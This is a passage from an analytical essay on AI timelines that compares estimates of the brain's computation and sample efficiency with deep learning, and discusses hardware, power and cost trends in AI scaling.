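Some researchers think the brain's important computing happens below the level of electrical signals. Sandberg and Bostrom list a 2002 suggestion by the philosopher Paul Thagard that individual protein molecules might be the brain's computing elements, which leads to an estimate of 10^23 FLOP/s. Jack Tuszynski, also on their list, reaches 10^28 by treating the building blocks of microtubules, the protein tubes that help give a cell its shape, as bits that can switch about every nanosecond.

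The brain's energy supply allows it to erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Both figures exceed this limit, Tuszynski's by a factor of more than a million. They could be right only if most of the operations erased no information, and most of the experts Carlsmith asked about this thought it very unlikely.

Chemistry also matters for learning. Sandberg and Bostrom note that about 200 kinds of molecule take part in changing the strength of synapses, and that lasting changes require neurons to switch genes on or off. Nobody knows whether a program could reproduce all forms of learning without modelling those genes. But many of the 200 kinds of molecule may be backups for a few basic functions. A synapse also contains so few copies of some molecules that their numbers fluctuate randomly, which suggests that a model could track averages and probabilities instead of individual molecules.

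The speed of chemical processes in neurons limits how much computation they could add. Reactions take from less than a millisecond to weeks, and switching genes on or off takes minutes to hours. Yet the rows for small molecules and proteins in Sandberg and Bostrom's table assume 10,000 updates a second for every substance in every compartment. With one update a second, the estimate for proteins would fall from 10^26 to 10^22.

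Genes would add much less. Suppose a program kept track of 20,000 genes in each of 86 billion neurons, and spent 1,000 FLOP on each gene once a minute:

(8.6 × 10^10) × 20,000 × 1,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

This is less than the top of Carlsmith's range, even though it models every gene separately in every cell.

A similar calculation applies to astrocytes, the glial cells that signal when a zebrafish's efforts aren't working. Their signals are mainly changes in calcium that usually last for seconds. Updating an astrocyte's effect on each of 10^15 synapses ten times a second, at 1 FLOP per update, would take 10^16 FLOP/s. The hormone-like signals between neurons that the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) links to mood, sleep and hunger are also slow.

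These calculations assume that a few operations per update are enough, which nobody has shown. Slow signals can also change what fast circuits do, so leaving them out could ruin a model even if including them would take little compute. Forecasts could be wrong because engineers might need knowledge of this chemistry that nobody yet has, which seems a more likely problem than a shortage of FLOP/s.

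### Brains built from simple neurons

A model of the fruit fly's brain works surprisingly well with very simple neurons, which is evidence against neurons' internal detail being essential. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* describes a simulation of the fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, the type that copied the layer-5 cell poorly. The simulation uses the wiring from a map of a real fly's brain and predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases.

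With its sugar-sensing neurons activated, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would make the motor neurons fire. The researchers checked this in living flies by switching the neurons on with light and watching the flies' behavior. The same model identified a small circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

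At 5 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, simulating the fly's neurons takes less than 10^9 FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what one AI chip can do. Simulating the human brain's 86 billion neurons with the same simple model would take about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and adding the synapses would bring the total to around 10^15. Carlsmith's central estimate is therefore roughly what a human brain would need if the neuron model used for the fly were detailed enough.

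The fly model is good evidence that wiring explains a lot, but it covers only a few, mostly innate behaviours. Predicting which neurons take part in feeding is much easier than predicting everything a fly will do, or how it learns. Fly neurons may also be a poor guide to the human cortex, where NMDA receptors on large dendrites account for most of the complexity that Beniaguev and colleagues found.

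Results from the roundworm *C. elegans* are less encouraging. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons relays critics' complaint that scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. The animal has only 302 neurons, so each one may have to do more, and evolution may have made use of details that a larger brain can ignore. But poor data could also explain the slow progress, because a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they connect or how each one responds.

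In late 2025 a team led by the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, and a Japanese university took the opposite approach and simulated the whole cortex of a mouse at rest on the supercomputer Fugaku. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the model, which represents the parts of individual neurons. It has nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation*. Running it proves that computers can handle this much detail across a whole cortex, but a simulation of a resting brain can't show whether the detail helps a mouse do anything.

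Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues review this work in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and conclude that the necessary level of detail is still an open question. They say scientists poorly understand the importance of electrical junctions between cells, particular proteins, glia and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits. Most current models leave those chemicals out. They also find that memory and the speed of connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does. A summary of their findings, *State of Brain Emulation* (2025), names the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier.

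### An experiment that could settle the question

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed building the most detailed model possible and simplifying it until its behaviour changed. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies. Researchers would record the activity of a living animal's neurons, then map the wiring and molecules of the same brain. No method can yet record every spike from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain, and scientists very rarely have activity and wiring data from the same individual.

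With such data, researchers could build a detailed model and a simple one of the same brain and test both in situations they hadn't used to build them. They could switch off particular neurons, or put the simulated body in a new environment and see whether it learned as the animal did. Then they could remove dendritic spikes, glia or slow chemical signals from the detailed model one at a time. If the model still behaved like the animal without a feature, that feature would be unnecessary, at least for the behaviour tested. They would eventually have to repeat the experiment on a piece of mammalian cortex, since they can't learn from a fly how much NMDA receptors matter in a person.

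A more direct experiment for human-level AI would compare networks' performance instead of their resemblance to an animal. Researchers could train a network of simple units and a network of units with realistic dendrites on the same difficult tasks, then measure the total computation each needed to do equally well. If a larger network of simple units could match the dendritic network with similar total computation, a neuron's internal detail would hardly affect the computation needed for human-level AI. If the dendritic network needed far less computation at every scale, the detail would matter, but as a better design for engineers to copy. Spieler and colleagues suggest connecting many small ELM neurons into layered networks, which would be a step toward this experiment.

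## Do deep networks learn as efficiently as brains?

A machine with a brain's computing power will be as capable as a person only if it uses that power equally well. That depends largely on its sample efficiency, or how little data it needs to reach a given level of performance. Deep networks need far more data than people do, and researchers disagree about whether that makes them worse learners.

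### What a child learns from

A person who took in three or four words a second for 16 hours a day from birth would have met about 1.5 billion words by the age of 20. Real people spend much of the day neither listening nor reading, so the true number must be several times lower. Apertus, the Swiss language model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and one of the models in the European Commission's worked examples was trained on 36 trillion. A token is often shorter than a word, but these models were still trained on thousands of times more text than anyone could hear or read.

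The table uses 10^14 synapses and Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain.

| | Person, by age 20 | Apertus, largest version |
|---|---|---|
| Words or tokens | at most 1.5 × 10^9 | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| Synapses or parameters | 10^14 | 7 × 10^10 |
| Total computation | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Computation per word or token | at least 4 × 10^14 FLOP | 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP |

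The brain and Apertus differ much less in total computation than in data. For each word it encounters, the brain performs about a thousand times as much computation as Apertus does per word in training, although most of that is for seeing, moving and the brain's other functions. Some of a person's sample efficiency may come from this extra computation. Similarly, Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models learned more from each token.

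Children also learn from much more than words. By Moravec's count, each eye detects about 10 million edges or motions a second. Over 20 years of waking life, that comes to 4 × 10^15 detections per eye, almost 300 times the number of tokens Apertus was trained on. But most of these signals repeat those from a moment earlier. People who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so sight can't account for much of the difference.

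The ability to act may matter more. A child who wonders whether a cup will break can drop it, and a child who doesn't understand a word can ask. Either way, the child gets the data most useful at that moment, while a language model in its main stage of training gets whatever text comes next.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) proposed that AI systems should learn to recognise handwritten characters, or to play Go and the video game Frostbite, from as little data as people need. It suggested they could do this by, for example, building models of cause and effect and reusing old knowledge in new combinations. Developers have since made most of their progress by using more data instead. *The New Associationism* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt that AI systems can serve as a model of human learning: they learn from much more data than people do, they use learning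 algorithms with no known biological counterpart, and they fail in ways people don't.

A fairer test would give both learners the same data. *A promise of LLMs* points out that researchers can train a language model on about as much language as a person encounters in a lifetime, then change its design to see what helps.

### What the genome can supply

Perhaps children need little data because they are born knowing a lot. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals owe much of their ability to their genes rather than to clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error.

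But the genome is far too small to describe a brain's wiring. To say which neuron a synapse connects to, it would have to pick out one of 86 billion, which takes about 36 bits. For 10^14 synapses that makes

10^14 × 36 = 3.6 × 10^15 bits.

The genome's 750 million bytes are 6 × 10^9 bits, which is 600,000 times too few to list the brain's synapses. Most synapses connect nearby cells, so a more efficient encoding could shorten the list, but even at one bit per synapse it would be more than 16,000 times too long to fit in the genome.

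Zador concluded that the genome must contain rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which. He called the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck, and suggested that it helps animals because compact rules have to be general. He advised AI researchers to look for good starting structures as well as better learning methods.

The argument limits how much a baby can inherit, but not how useful the inheritance is. The program that defines and trains a language model can take up less than a megabyte, so the genome has ample room for a sophisticated learning algorithm, many instincts, and drives that direct a child's attention to faces and speech. But the genome also has to build the rest of the body, and nobody knows how much of it encodes the learning algorithm, instincts, and drives.

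Genes also cannot contain knowledge of recent inventions. People learn to read, drive and write computer programs, and evolution has had no time to prepare them for any of these. Whatever inherited abilities help them must be fairly general.

Some researchers reply that a model's training corresponds to both evolution and childhood, so comparing it with childhood alone is unfair. A trained language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input without changing any of its weights, much as a child learns quickly because evolution has prepared its brain. This is a good point, but at two bytes per parameter, Apertus's weights take up 140 billion bytes, nearly 200 times as much as the human genome. Evolution can't have passed on anything close to that much detail, so a person must learn a lot of it from a small amount of experience. A model also loses what it learned from its input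 once that text is gone.

### Are brains short of data?

Another explanation is that the brain is a very large network with little data to learn from. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best use of training compute is to increase a language model's size and its data together, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this result to people and concludes that a brain would ideally learn from roughly 10,000 times more data than we see in a lifetime. If so, people may learn from so little data just because their lives are short, and their doing so doesn't prove that the brain has a better algorithm.

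Evolution may have favored such a brain because growing extra synapses was less of a burden than lengthening childhood. For a language model, doubling the parameters adds as much to the training compute as doubling the data does. For an animal, a brain twice as large needs more food, but a childhood twice as long means many more chances to die before reproducing.

The size of the shortage depends on what counts as a data point. At 20 data points per synapse, 10^14 synapses would need 2 × 10^15. The table compares this with the billion-second life in Cotra's lifetime anchor.

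| Data points per second | Basis | Data points in 10^9 seconds | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seconds of experience | 10^9 | 2 million-fold |
| 10 | Images a person can recognise | 10^10 | 200,000-fold |
| 200 | Fastest that neurons usually fire | 2 × 10^11 | 10,000-fold |
| 10 million | Edges and motions from one eye | 10^16 | None |

The 10,000-fold figure is one of many possible answers. By the last count, people get five times more data than they need. Hoffmann's team measured text in tokens, which have no obvious equivalent for a brain.

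Their work also contains a test of whether size can make up for missing data. They fitted a formula to the error that language models make when predicting text:

error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In a huge network the middle term almost vanishes, but the last one stays. A person who met 1.5 billion words would have had about 2 billion tokens, and with that much data the error can't fall below 2.7, however large the network. A network with 20 tokens per parameter reaches the same error after about 13 billion tokens. By this formula, then, unlimited size reduces the need for data only six- or sevenfold, while people and current models differ by a factor of thousands.

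So the argument is hard to defend. If brains follow the same law as language models, their size explains little of their sample efficiency, and they probably do have a better algorithm. Otherwise, there is no reason to apply the 20-to-1 ratio to them. The test isn't conclusive, because the formula describes models that read each text once, while brains may replay their experiences. The formula also measures only how well models predict the next token, which is a small part of what people learn.

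Steven Byrnes, who also criticised Dettmers's calculation, grants in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that the argument probably has some truth. But he objects that people who practise a skill tend to reach a plateau, which would be odd if their brains were still short of data, though he admits that the evidence on ageing is mixed. He also thinks the brain's learning algorithms differ too much from a language model's to follow the same law.

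A weaker version of the idea, that spare capacity helps a learner get more out of limited data, seems more plausible. The Santa Fe Institute's *Upending assumptions about learning inspired by an AI phenomenon* describes a proposal by Marina Dubova and a co-author that people may learn complex representations with excess capacity, as large networks do, rather than by simplifying and forgetting. Byrnes suggests that spare capacity could help by letting a learner keep track of a vast number of unlikely guesses about the world, in case evidence for one of them builds up. Nearly all the guesses are wrong, so the learner can discard most of them later. This would explain why engineers get better results by training a large model and then shrinking it than by training a small one.

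### Byrnes on a missing algorithm

Byrnes believes that the brain has a learning algorithm that AI researchers haven't found, and that it will run on modest hardware once they find it. He sees a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from early 2023 would be enough for human-level AI at human speed. By human-level he means able to do original science as well as John von Neumann. He allows about three years for people to make the method efficient after it becomes widely known.

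His estimate starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes crossing synapses, and takes low values throughout:

1. He thinks 10^14 is a better guess than 10^15 for the number of synapses, and 0.1 spikes a second better than 1. This gives 10^13 to 10^14 events a second.
2. He allows 1 FLOP for each event instead of up to 100.
3. He then takes off a large factor, perhaps 100, because programmers who understood the algorithm could write it directly for a computer chip instead of imitating neurons.

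His example for the third step is the Super Nintendo, a 3-megahertz games console from 1990. A near-perfect emulator struggled to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, while less exact emulators ran the same games well on 25-megahertz computers.

Byrnes concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the graphics card in his example, performs 8.3 × 10^13. He doesn't justify the factor of 100, but his conclusion hardly depends on it, since the first two steps already bring the figure down to 10^14 or less.

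His argument about memory is shakier. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of learned information, about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He thinks the figure is so low partly because brains have to store the same thing many times. An image network needs only one edge detector, while the visual cortex probably has to learn edge detection separately for each small part of the visual field. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The new limit exceeds the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed for the card, but he stands by his probabilities.

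Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, objected that training would take about 1,000 such cards because of the memory it needs. He thought compressing the brain's memories would increase the computation needed to use them.

If Byrnes is right, training could also take little computation. A person's first 20 years take only 20 times as much computation as one year of adult work, whereas Karnofsky had suggested a ratio of several hundred million for AI. Twenty years at 10^14 FLOP/s comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what Apertus used. Hardware would then have stopped being the obstacle years ago, and the timing of human-level AI would depend only on when researchers found the missing algorithm, as critics of Cotra's lifetime anchor argued. Byrnes's main reason for doubt is that researchers may miss an important principle and make up for it with far more computation.

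Several people have proposed candidates for the missing algorithm. *Creating Intelligence* (Overmann, 2026) describes a memory that learns by switching connections on rather than adjusting their strengths. Overmann thinks the neocortex and the cerebellum both work this way. The memory's core takes about 50 lines of code, but so far the method has produced only small models of particular mental functions, and basic language is still a goal for future research.

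### Hinton on backpropagation

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop modern neural networks, began to suspect in 2023 that machines have a better learning algorithm than brains. Deep networks learn by backpropagation, which works backward through the network to calculate how to adjust each weight. Neuroscientists have not established that the brain does anything equivalent. Hinton pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and that the language models of the time had at most about a trillion, yet a model knew far more facts than any one person. Backpropagation therefore seemed to store more knowledge in each connection.

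Machines have a second advantage in Hinton's account. Many identical copies of a model can each read different text and then combine what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. People can share what they know only by talking or writing, which is much slower.

The comparison of connections doesn't show that backpropagation learns more from the same experience, because the models had read thousands of times more than a person. Apertus was trained on more than 200 tokens for each parameter, while a 20-year-old has encountered at most one word for every 70,000 synapses. Hinton himself recognised this difference. A brain has a huge number of connections and a short life, so it needs to learn as much as possible from each experience, and it may be good at that. A model may instead be good at storing knowledge compactly, which it needs to do because it has few connections and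 a huge amount of text to learn from.

Byrnes agrees that language models store a great deal, and guesses that one holds about 100 times as much linguistic information as an adult brain. He thinks people are better at working out how to do tasks they don't already know how to do. If he is right, he and Hinton could both be correct, because they are measuring different things. The timing of human-level AI would then depend on whether a large enough store of knowledge and practice can substitute for quick learning.

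### A claimed proof that learning from data can't work

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that nobody can build human-like AI by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect examples of what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The method has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that responds to situations roughly as people do.

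The standard for success is very low. Suppose a situation has ten possible responses and two of them are human-like, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The program only has to beat 20% by a small margin ε(n), where n measures how complicated the situations are, and the method doesn't have to find such a program every time. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d. According to the theorem, no method can meet this standard in polynomial time, so the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of n.

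The proof works by contradiction:

1. It uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. Earlier work by Shuichi Hirahara implies that no fast method can tell which.
2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behaviour. A solver could give it the puzzle's examples instead.
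3. The solver would then test the resulting program on fresh examples. If it beat guessing, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second.
4. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so the learning method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs greatly from a human mind, however impressive it looks.

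The flaw is in the second step. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that the puzzle's examples can follow almost any pattern, while human behaviour has a lot of structure. For instance, chess players' moves obey the rules of chess. So a method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the puzzle. The theorem shows only that no method can learn every pattern quickly, which computer scientists already knew.

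Guerzhoy also notes that the same proof would show that a computer can't learn to label photographs, since the mathematics doesn't depend on the examples being about people. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Deep networks learned to label photographs because their design suited the structure of natural images, and the proof doesn't exclude a design that suits human behaviour.

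To repair the proof, somebody would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it includes something both important and impossible to learn. It's easy to find something impossible to learn, such as predicting messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but failing at that wouldn't stop a machine from doing people's work. Guerzhoy claims only that this proof leaves open whether human-like AI is possible.

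Children also pose a problem for the theorem, since they learn much of human behaviour from examples. Their inherited structure presumably makes this feasible, and the proof doesn't show that engineers couldn't build in something with the same effect.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, applies this reasoning to evolution. Arguments of this kind depend on unproven conjectures, chiefly P ≠ NP, which says that some problems have answers that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. Physical processes on Earth produced people who can talk. If no physical process could do that in a reasonable time, either the conjecture is false or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident.

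### What slow learning means for the date

Some sceptics make a more modest argument that doesn't depend on a proof. They think poor sample efficiency alone puts human-level AI well beyond the early 2030s. Most jobs regularly involve situations nobody has met before, and a system that needs many examples of each will keep failing at them. Developers can pay people to write examples that cover the failures, but others will keep appearing. On this view, human-level AI needs a new approach, and no approach is likely to go from its first papers to a finished system in seven years.

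One reply is that a machine doesn't have to learn as efficiently as a person to replace one. If it works a hundred times faster and costs a thousandth as much, it can try many approaches where a person would have to pick one. Language models have since helped to settle long-open problems in mathematics, so needing a lot of data hasn't confined them to familiar questions. Seven years may also be long enough for a new approach to develop. In 2018 few people took large language models seriously, and by 2025 they could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

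Slow learning also leaves a lot of room for improvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that language models need about 100,000 times as much computation as people to learn. It divides 10^29 FLOP, which it supposes would train a model as capable as a person, by the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime. Both numbers are very uncertain. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation would, on its own, allow a ratio anywhere from 1,000 to 10 million.

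If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, closing a 100,000-fold gap will take about ten and a half years. In a scenario from the same work, AI takes over much of AI research and algorithms improve eightfold a year, which would cut the time to five and a half years. The gap need not close if developers can afford 10^29 FLOP. But at 20 tokens per parameter, that training run would need nearly 600 trillion tokens, 16 times as many as the larger of the two models above. Besides paying for the computation, developers would have to find or generate that much useful data, or get more from the data they have.

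## Will computing power keep growing?

If effective compute keeps growing at its recent rate, a brain estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s instead of 10^15 would push back Cotra's forecast date by little more than ten years. If chips and budgets stopped growing and only algorithms kept improving, at threefold a year, the delay would be about 23 years. If algorithmic progress also slowed to the 1.3-fold a year in the 2020 forecast, the delay would be about 95 years. So a high estimate for the brain pushes human-level AI beyond this century only if growth slows sharply.

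### Dettmers's case that chips have stopped improving

In his December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues that moving data between a chip's memory and its arithmetic circuits limits useful computing power. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the resources needed for arithmetic, but the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. His example is caches, the small memories close to the arithmetic circuits, which all use the same technology but are slower when they are larger because their contents sit further away. Memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Engineers could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 operations a second, he writes, but they couldn't supply it with data fast enough to make the speed useful.

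Dettmers also says that GPUs, the chips that run most AI, stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, engineers have added circuits specialised for multiplying grids of numbers, put faster memory next to the processor, and cut the length of the numbers from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4. Each of these changes works only once. Halving the length roughly doubles the speed, but Dettmers's own research on number formats persuaded him that going further would either save memory and slow the arithmetic, or speed up the arithmetic and use more memory. He expects improvements in how chips work together in a rack or a data centre to run out in 2026 or 2027.

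This matters because each equal gain in an AI system's performance takes several times as much computation as the last. Falling chip prices used to offset most of the increase. Without them, developers have to pay for the extra computation themselves. Dettmers concludes that we have "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

Dettmers's title claims more than this argument can support, partly because he defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) to include physical work. He doubts that robots will learn most of that work, since data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. A computer that did all of people's cognitive work but couldn't fold laundry would count as human-level AI in most of the forecasts discussed so far, but not as AGI by his definition. His hardware argument applies to both human-level AI and AGI.

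### How much of a chip's capacity gets used

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later in *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025). He argues that developers waste most of the computing capacity they already have. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of it, and systems that answer users often use less than 10%.

Utilisation is the useful arithmetic a system performs divided by the most its chips could perform. Suppose 1,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each are training a model with 70 billion parameters, and get through 480,000 tokens a second. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the useful work is

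6 × (7 × 10^10) × 480,000 ≈ 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The peak is 10^18, so utilisation is 20%. Perfect software would train the same model five times as fast on the same chips.

Utilisation is lower when a model answers users, mostly because of the data movement that Dettmers describes. To write one token, a chip reads every parameter from memory but does only two operations with each. Suppose the 70 billion parameters take one byte each, and the chip reads 4 trillion bytes a second. Reading them takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.14 milliseconds, so the chip spends less than 1% of the time computing. If it writes a token for each of 50 users at once, it uses every parameter 50 times per reading, and utilisation rises to 40%. In practice it also has to read each user's earlier text, which lowers utilisation.

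Fu and Dettmers are therefore partly describing the same thing. Low utilisation leaves room to improve, but it comes partly from physical limits that better software can only work around. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain that developers could make only once, like the changes Dettmers lists. Fu also suggests training with 4-bit numbers, which might add another factor of four over 16-bit training. Even the combined 20-fold gain would equal only about two and a half years of growth at the rate of the largest data centres.

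Fu also argues that developers trained the models of late 2025 on older hardware, so those models couldn't show what clusters of 100,000 or more new chips would achieve. The timeline of one data centre in Memphis fits this. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first 110,000 new chips there to about October 2025, only two months before Dettmers wrote.

### What happened in the following year

The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. The largest data centre had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. By November 2026, Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had 1.475 million, according to Epoch AI.

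The compute used in the largest training runs grew somewhat faster, at four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla, who heads Epoch AI, couldn't think of any other part of the economy where inputs were growing so fast. A training run can grow faster than the largest site if it lasts longer or uses several sites. Across the whole industry, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

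None of this shows that Dettmers is wrong about chips, because his claim is about performance per dollar, and companies can also get more computing power by spending more. Dividing Epoch AI's estimates of computing power by its estimates of cost at several sites gives a rough check of his claim. The figures for the other sites come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, and the costs cover the whole data centre.

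| Data centre | Main chips | Cost per H100-equivalent | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, October 2025 | Nvidia GB200 | $32,700 | 0.86 kW |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | $32,200 | 0.85 kW |
| Stargate Abilene, November 2026 | Nvidia B300 | $30,600 | 0.81 kW |
| Lake Mariner, October 2026 | Google TPU v7 | $27,300 | 0.72 kW |
| New Carlisle, October 2026 | Amazon Trainium | $48,000 | 1.27 kW |
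| Horinger, China, November 2026 | Huawei Ascend | $79,000 | 2.10 kW |

Colossus 2 quadrupled in size over those eight months at almost the same cost per unit. Dettmers would expect this, but eight months is too short to show a trend, and the two kinds of Nvidia chip belong to the same generation. Small differences in the table may also come from errors in the estimates, because Epoch AI expects about a fifth of its power estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

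Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, looks like a bigger step. Epoch AI projects that a data centre in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will hold 196,800 Rubin chips and 202,000 B300s, equivalent to 2.25 million H100s in all. A B300 is equivalent to two and a half H100s, so if the centre holds no other chips, each Rubin is equivalent to about nine. That is a 3.5-fold gain in one generation at the same 8-bit precision, so it doesn't come from lowering precision. Whether it also improves performance per dollar depends on what a Rubin chip costs to buy and run.

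Memory has improved as well. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Hardware got better at moving data relative to arithmetic that year, whereas Dettmers expects data movement to fall further and further behind. However, he did allow for gains from faster memory and better-connected racks, and the date by which he predicts they will run out, the end of 2027, has not yet passed.

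The plateau he expected in AI performance hasn't appeared yet either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that its score of 174 was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Better algorithms could account for some of the improvement, so the result isn't a clean test of whether scaling still works.

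### Power, money and permission

Growth that depends on building more hardware has to slow eventually. Colossus 2, the largest site, can draw 1,246 megawatts for its computers. If the largest site's computing power kept doubling every seven months with no improvement in efficiency, it would need about 44 gigawatts by late 2029, four times New York City's peak demand. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks can draw a combined 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling.

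Plans for the next two years fall short of that pace. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which the company expects to complete in 2028. Its planned capacity is 2,263 megawatts, less than twice that of Colossus 2. More efficient chips should make up part of the difference. Epoch AI's projections for Hyperion, a Meta data centre due in 2028, imply about 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly half the figure for Colossus 2. Even so, Hyperion's projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents would mean a doubling time of about ten months instead of seven.

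Some companies plan to build faster. SpaceX had 3.6 gigawatts under construction in November 2026 and planned about 13 gigawatts for 2027. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) compare this with all the capacity Google built from 1999 to 2026. They think the plan is possible and have identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts. Many readers of their earlier analysis called even 10 gigawatts impossible.

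Money may run short before electricity does. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's spending to about $2.6 trillion a year, around 8% of current US GDP. No company could spend that much unless AI brought in enormous revenue, and investors would have to provide much of the money before knowing whether it would.

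Dettmers thinks the current construction of data centres is reasonable, given how much people use AI, but he sees a related danger for the companies building them. If better methods start to matter more than scale, small developers could use cheap open models to catch up, and the expensive data centres would become a burden.

Local opposition can also slow construction, because developers need permits for buildings, power lines and generators. So far, they have often overcome or avoided such obstacles. The owner of Colossus 2 installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi to power it quickly, and Epoch AI suggests this may have secured faster approval. If one town rejects a data centre, the developer may build it elsewhere, and the sites Epoch AI follows are spread over Texas, Ohio, Virginia and several other states. Opposition would slow total construction much more if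 it spread to most places with spare power.

So growth in computing power will probably continue for about two more years, at a somewhat lower rate, and then depend on how much money AI earns. Dettmers may be right that chips alone can no longer sustain this growth, but he may have misjudged how soon that will matter.

### The falling cost of a given score

AI could get much cheaper even if chips never improved. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents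 a question.

Roodman and Bye say this is six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing. If they are comparing logarithmic rates, computing got about 1.5 times cheaper each year over the period they use. Cheaper hardware would then account for a factor of 1.5 out of 13, and everything else for a factor of more than eight. Everything else includes smaller models, better training, better use of the chips and competition between sellers. Costs fell fastest, 75-fold a year, just after a model first reached a given score. Two years later, they were falling 4.7-fold a year. One explanation Roodman and Bye offer is that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge extra for it.

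*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other measurements of the annual fall in price, ranging from about threefold, on one set of competition mathematics problems, to a thousandfold. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the fall comes from investors letting AI companies sell at a loss. Another reader pointed out that the cost of real work includes failed attempts and paying someone to check the result, which probably don't get cheaper as fast.

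The 13-fold figure also measures how quickly existing AI capabilities get cheaper, not how quickly AI gains new ones. If the first human-level system were too expensive to use, a trend like this could make it affordable within a few years. It could make that system arrive sooner only if the same improvements also made training cheaper.

### The largest cluster and 10^21

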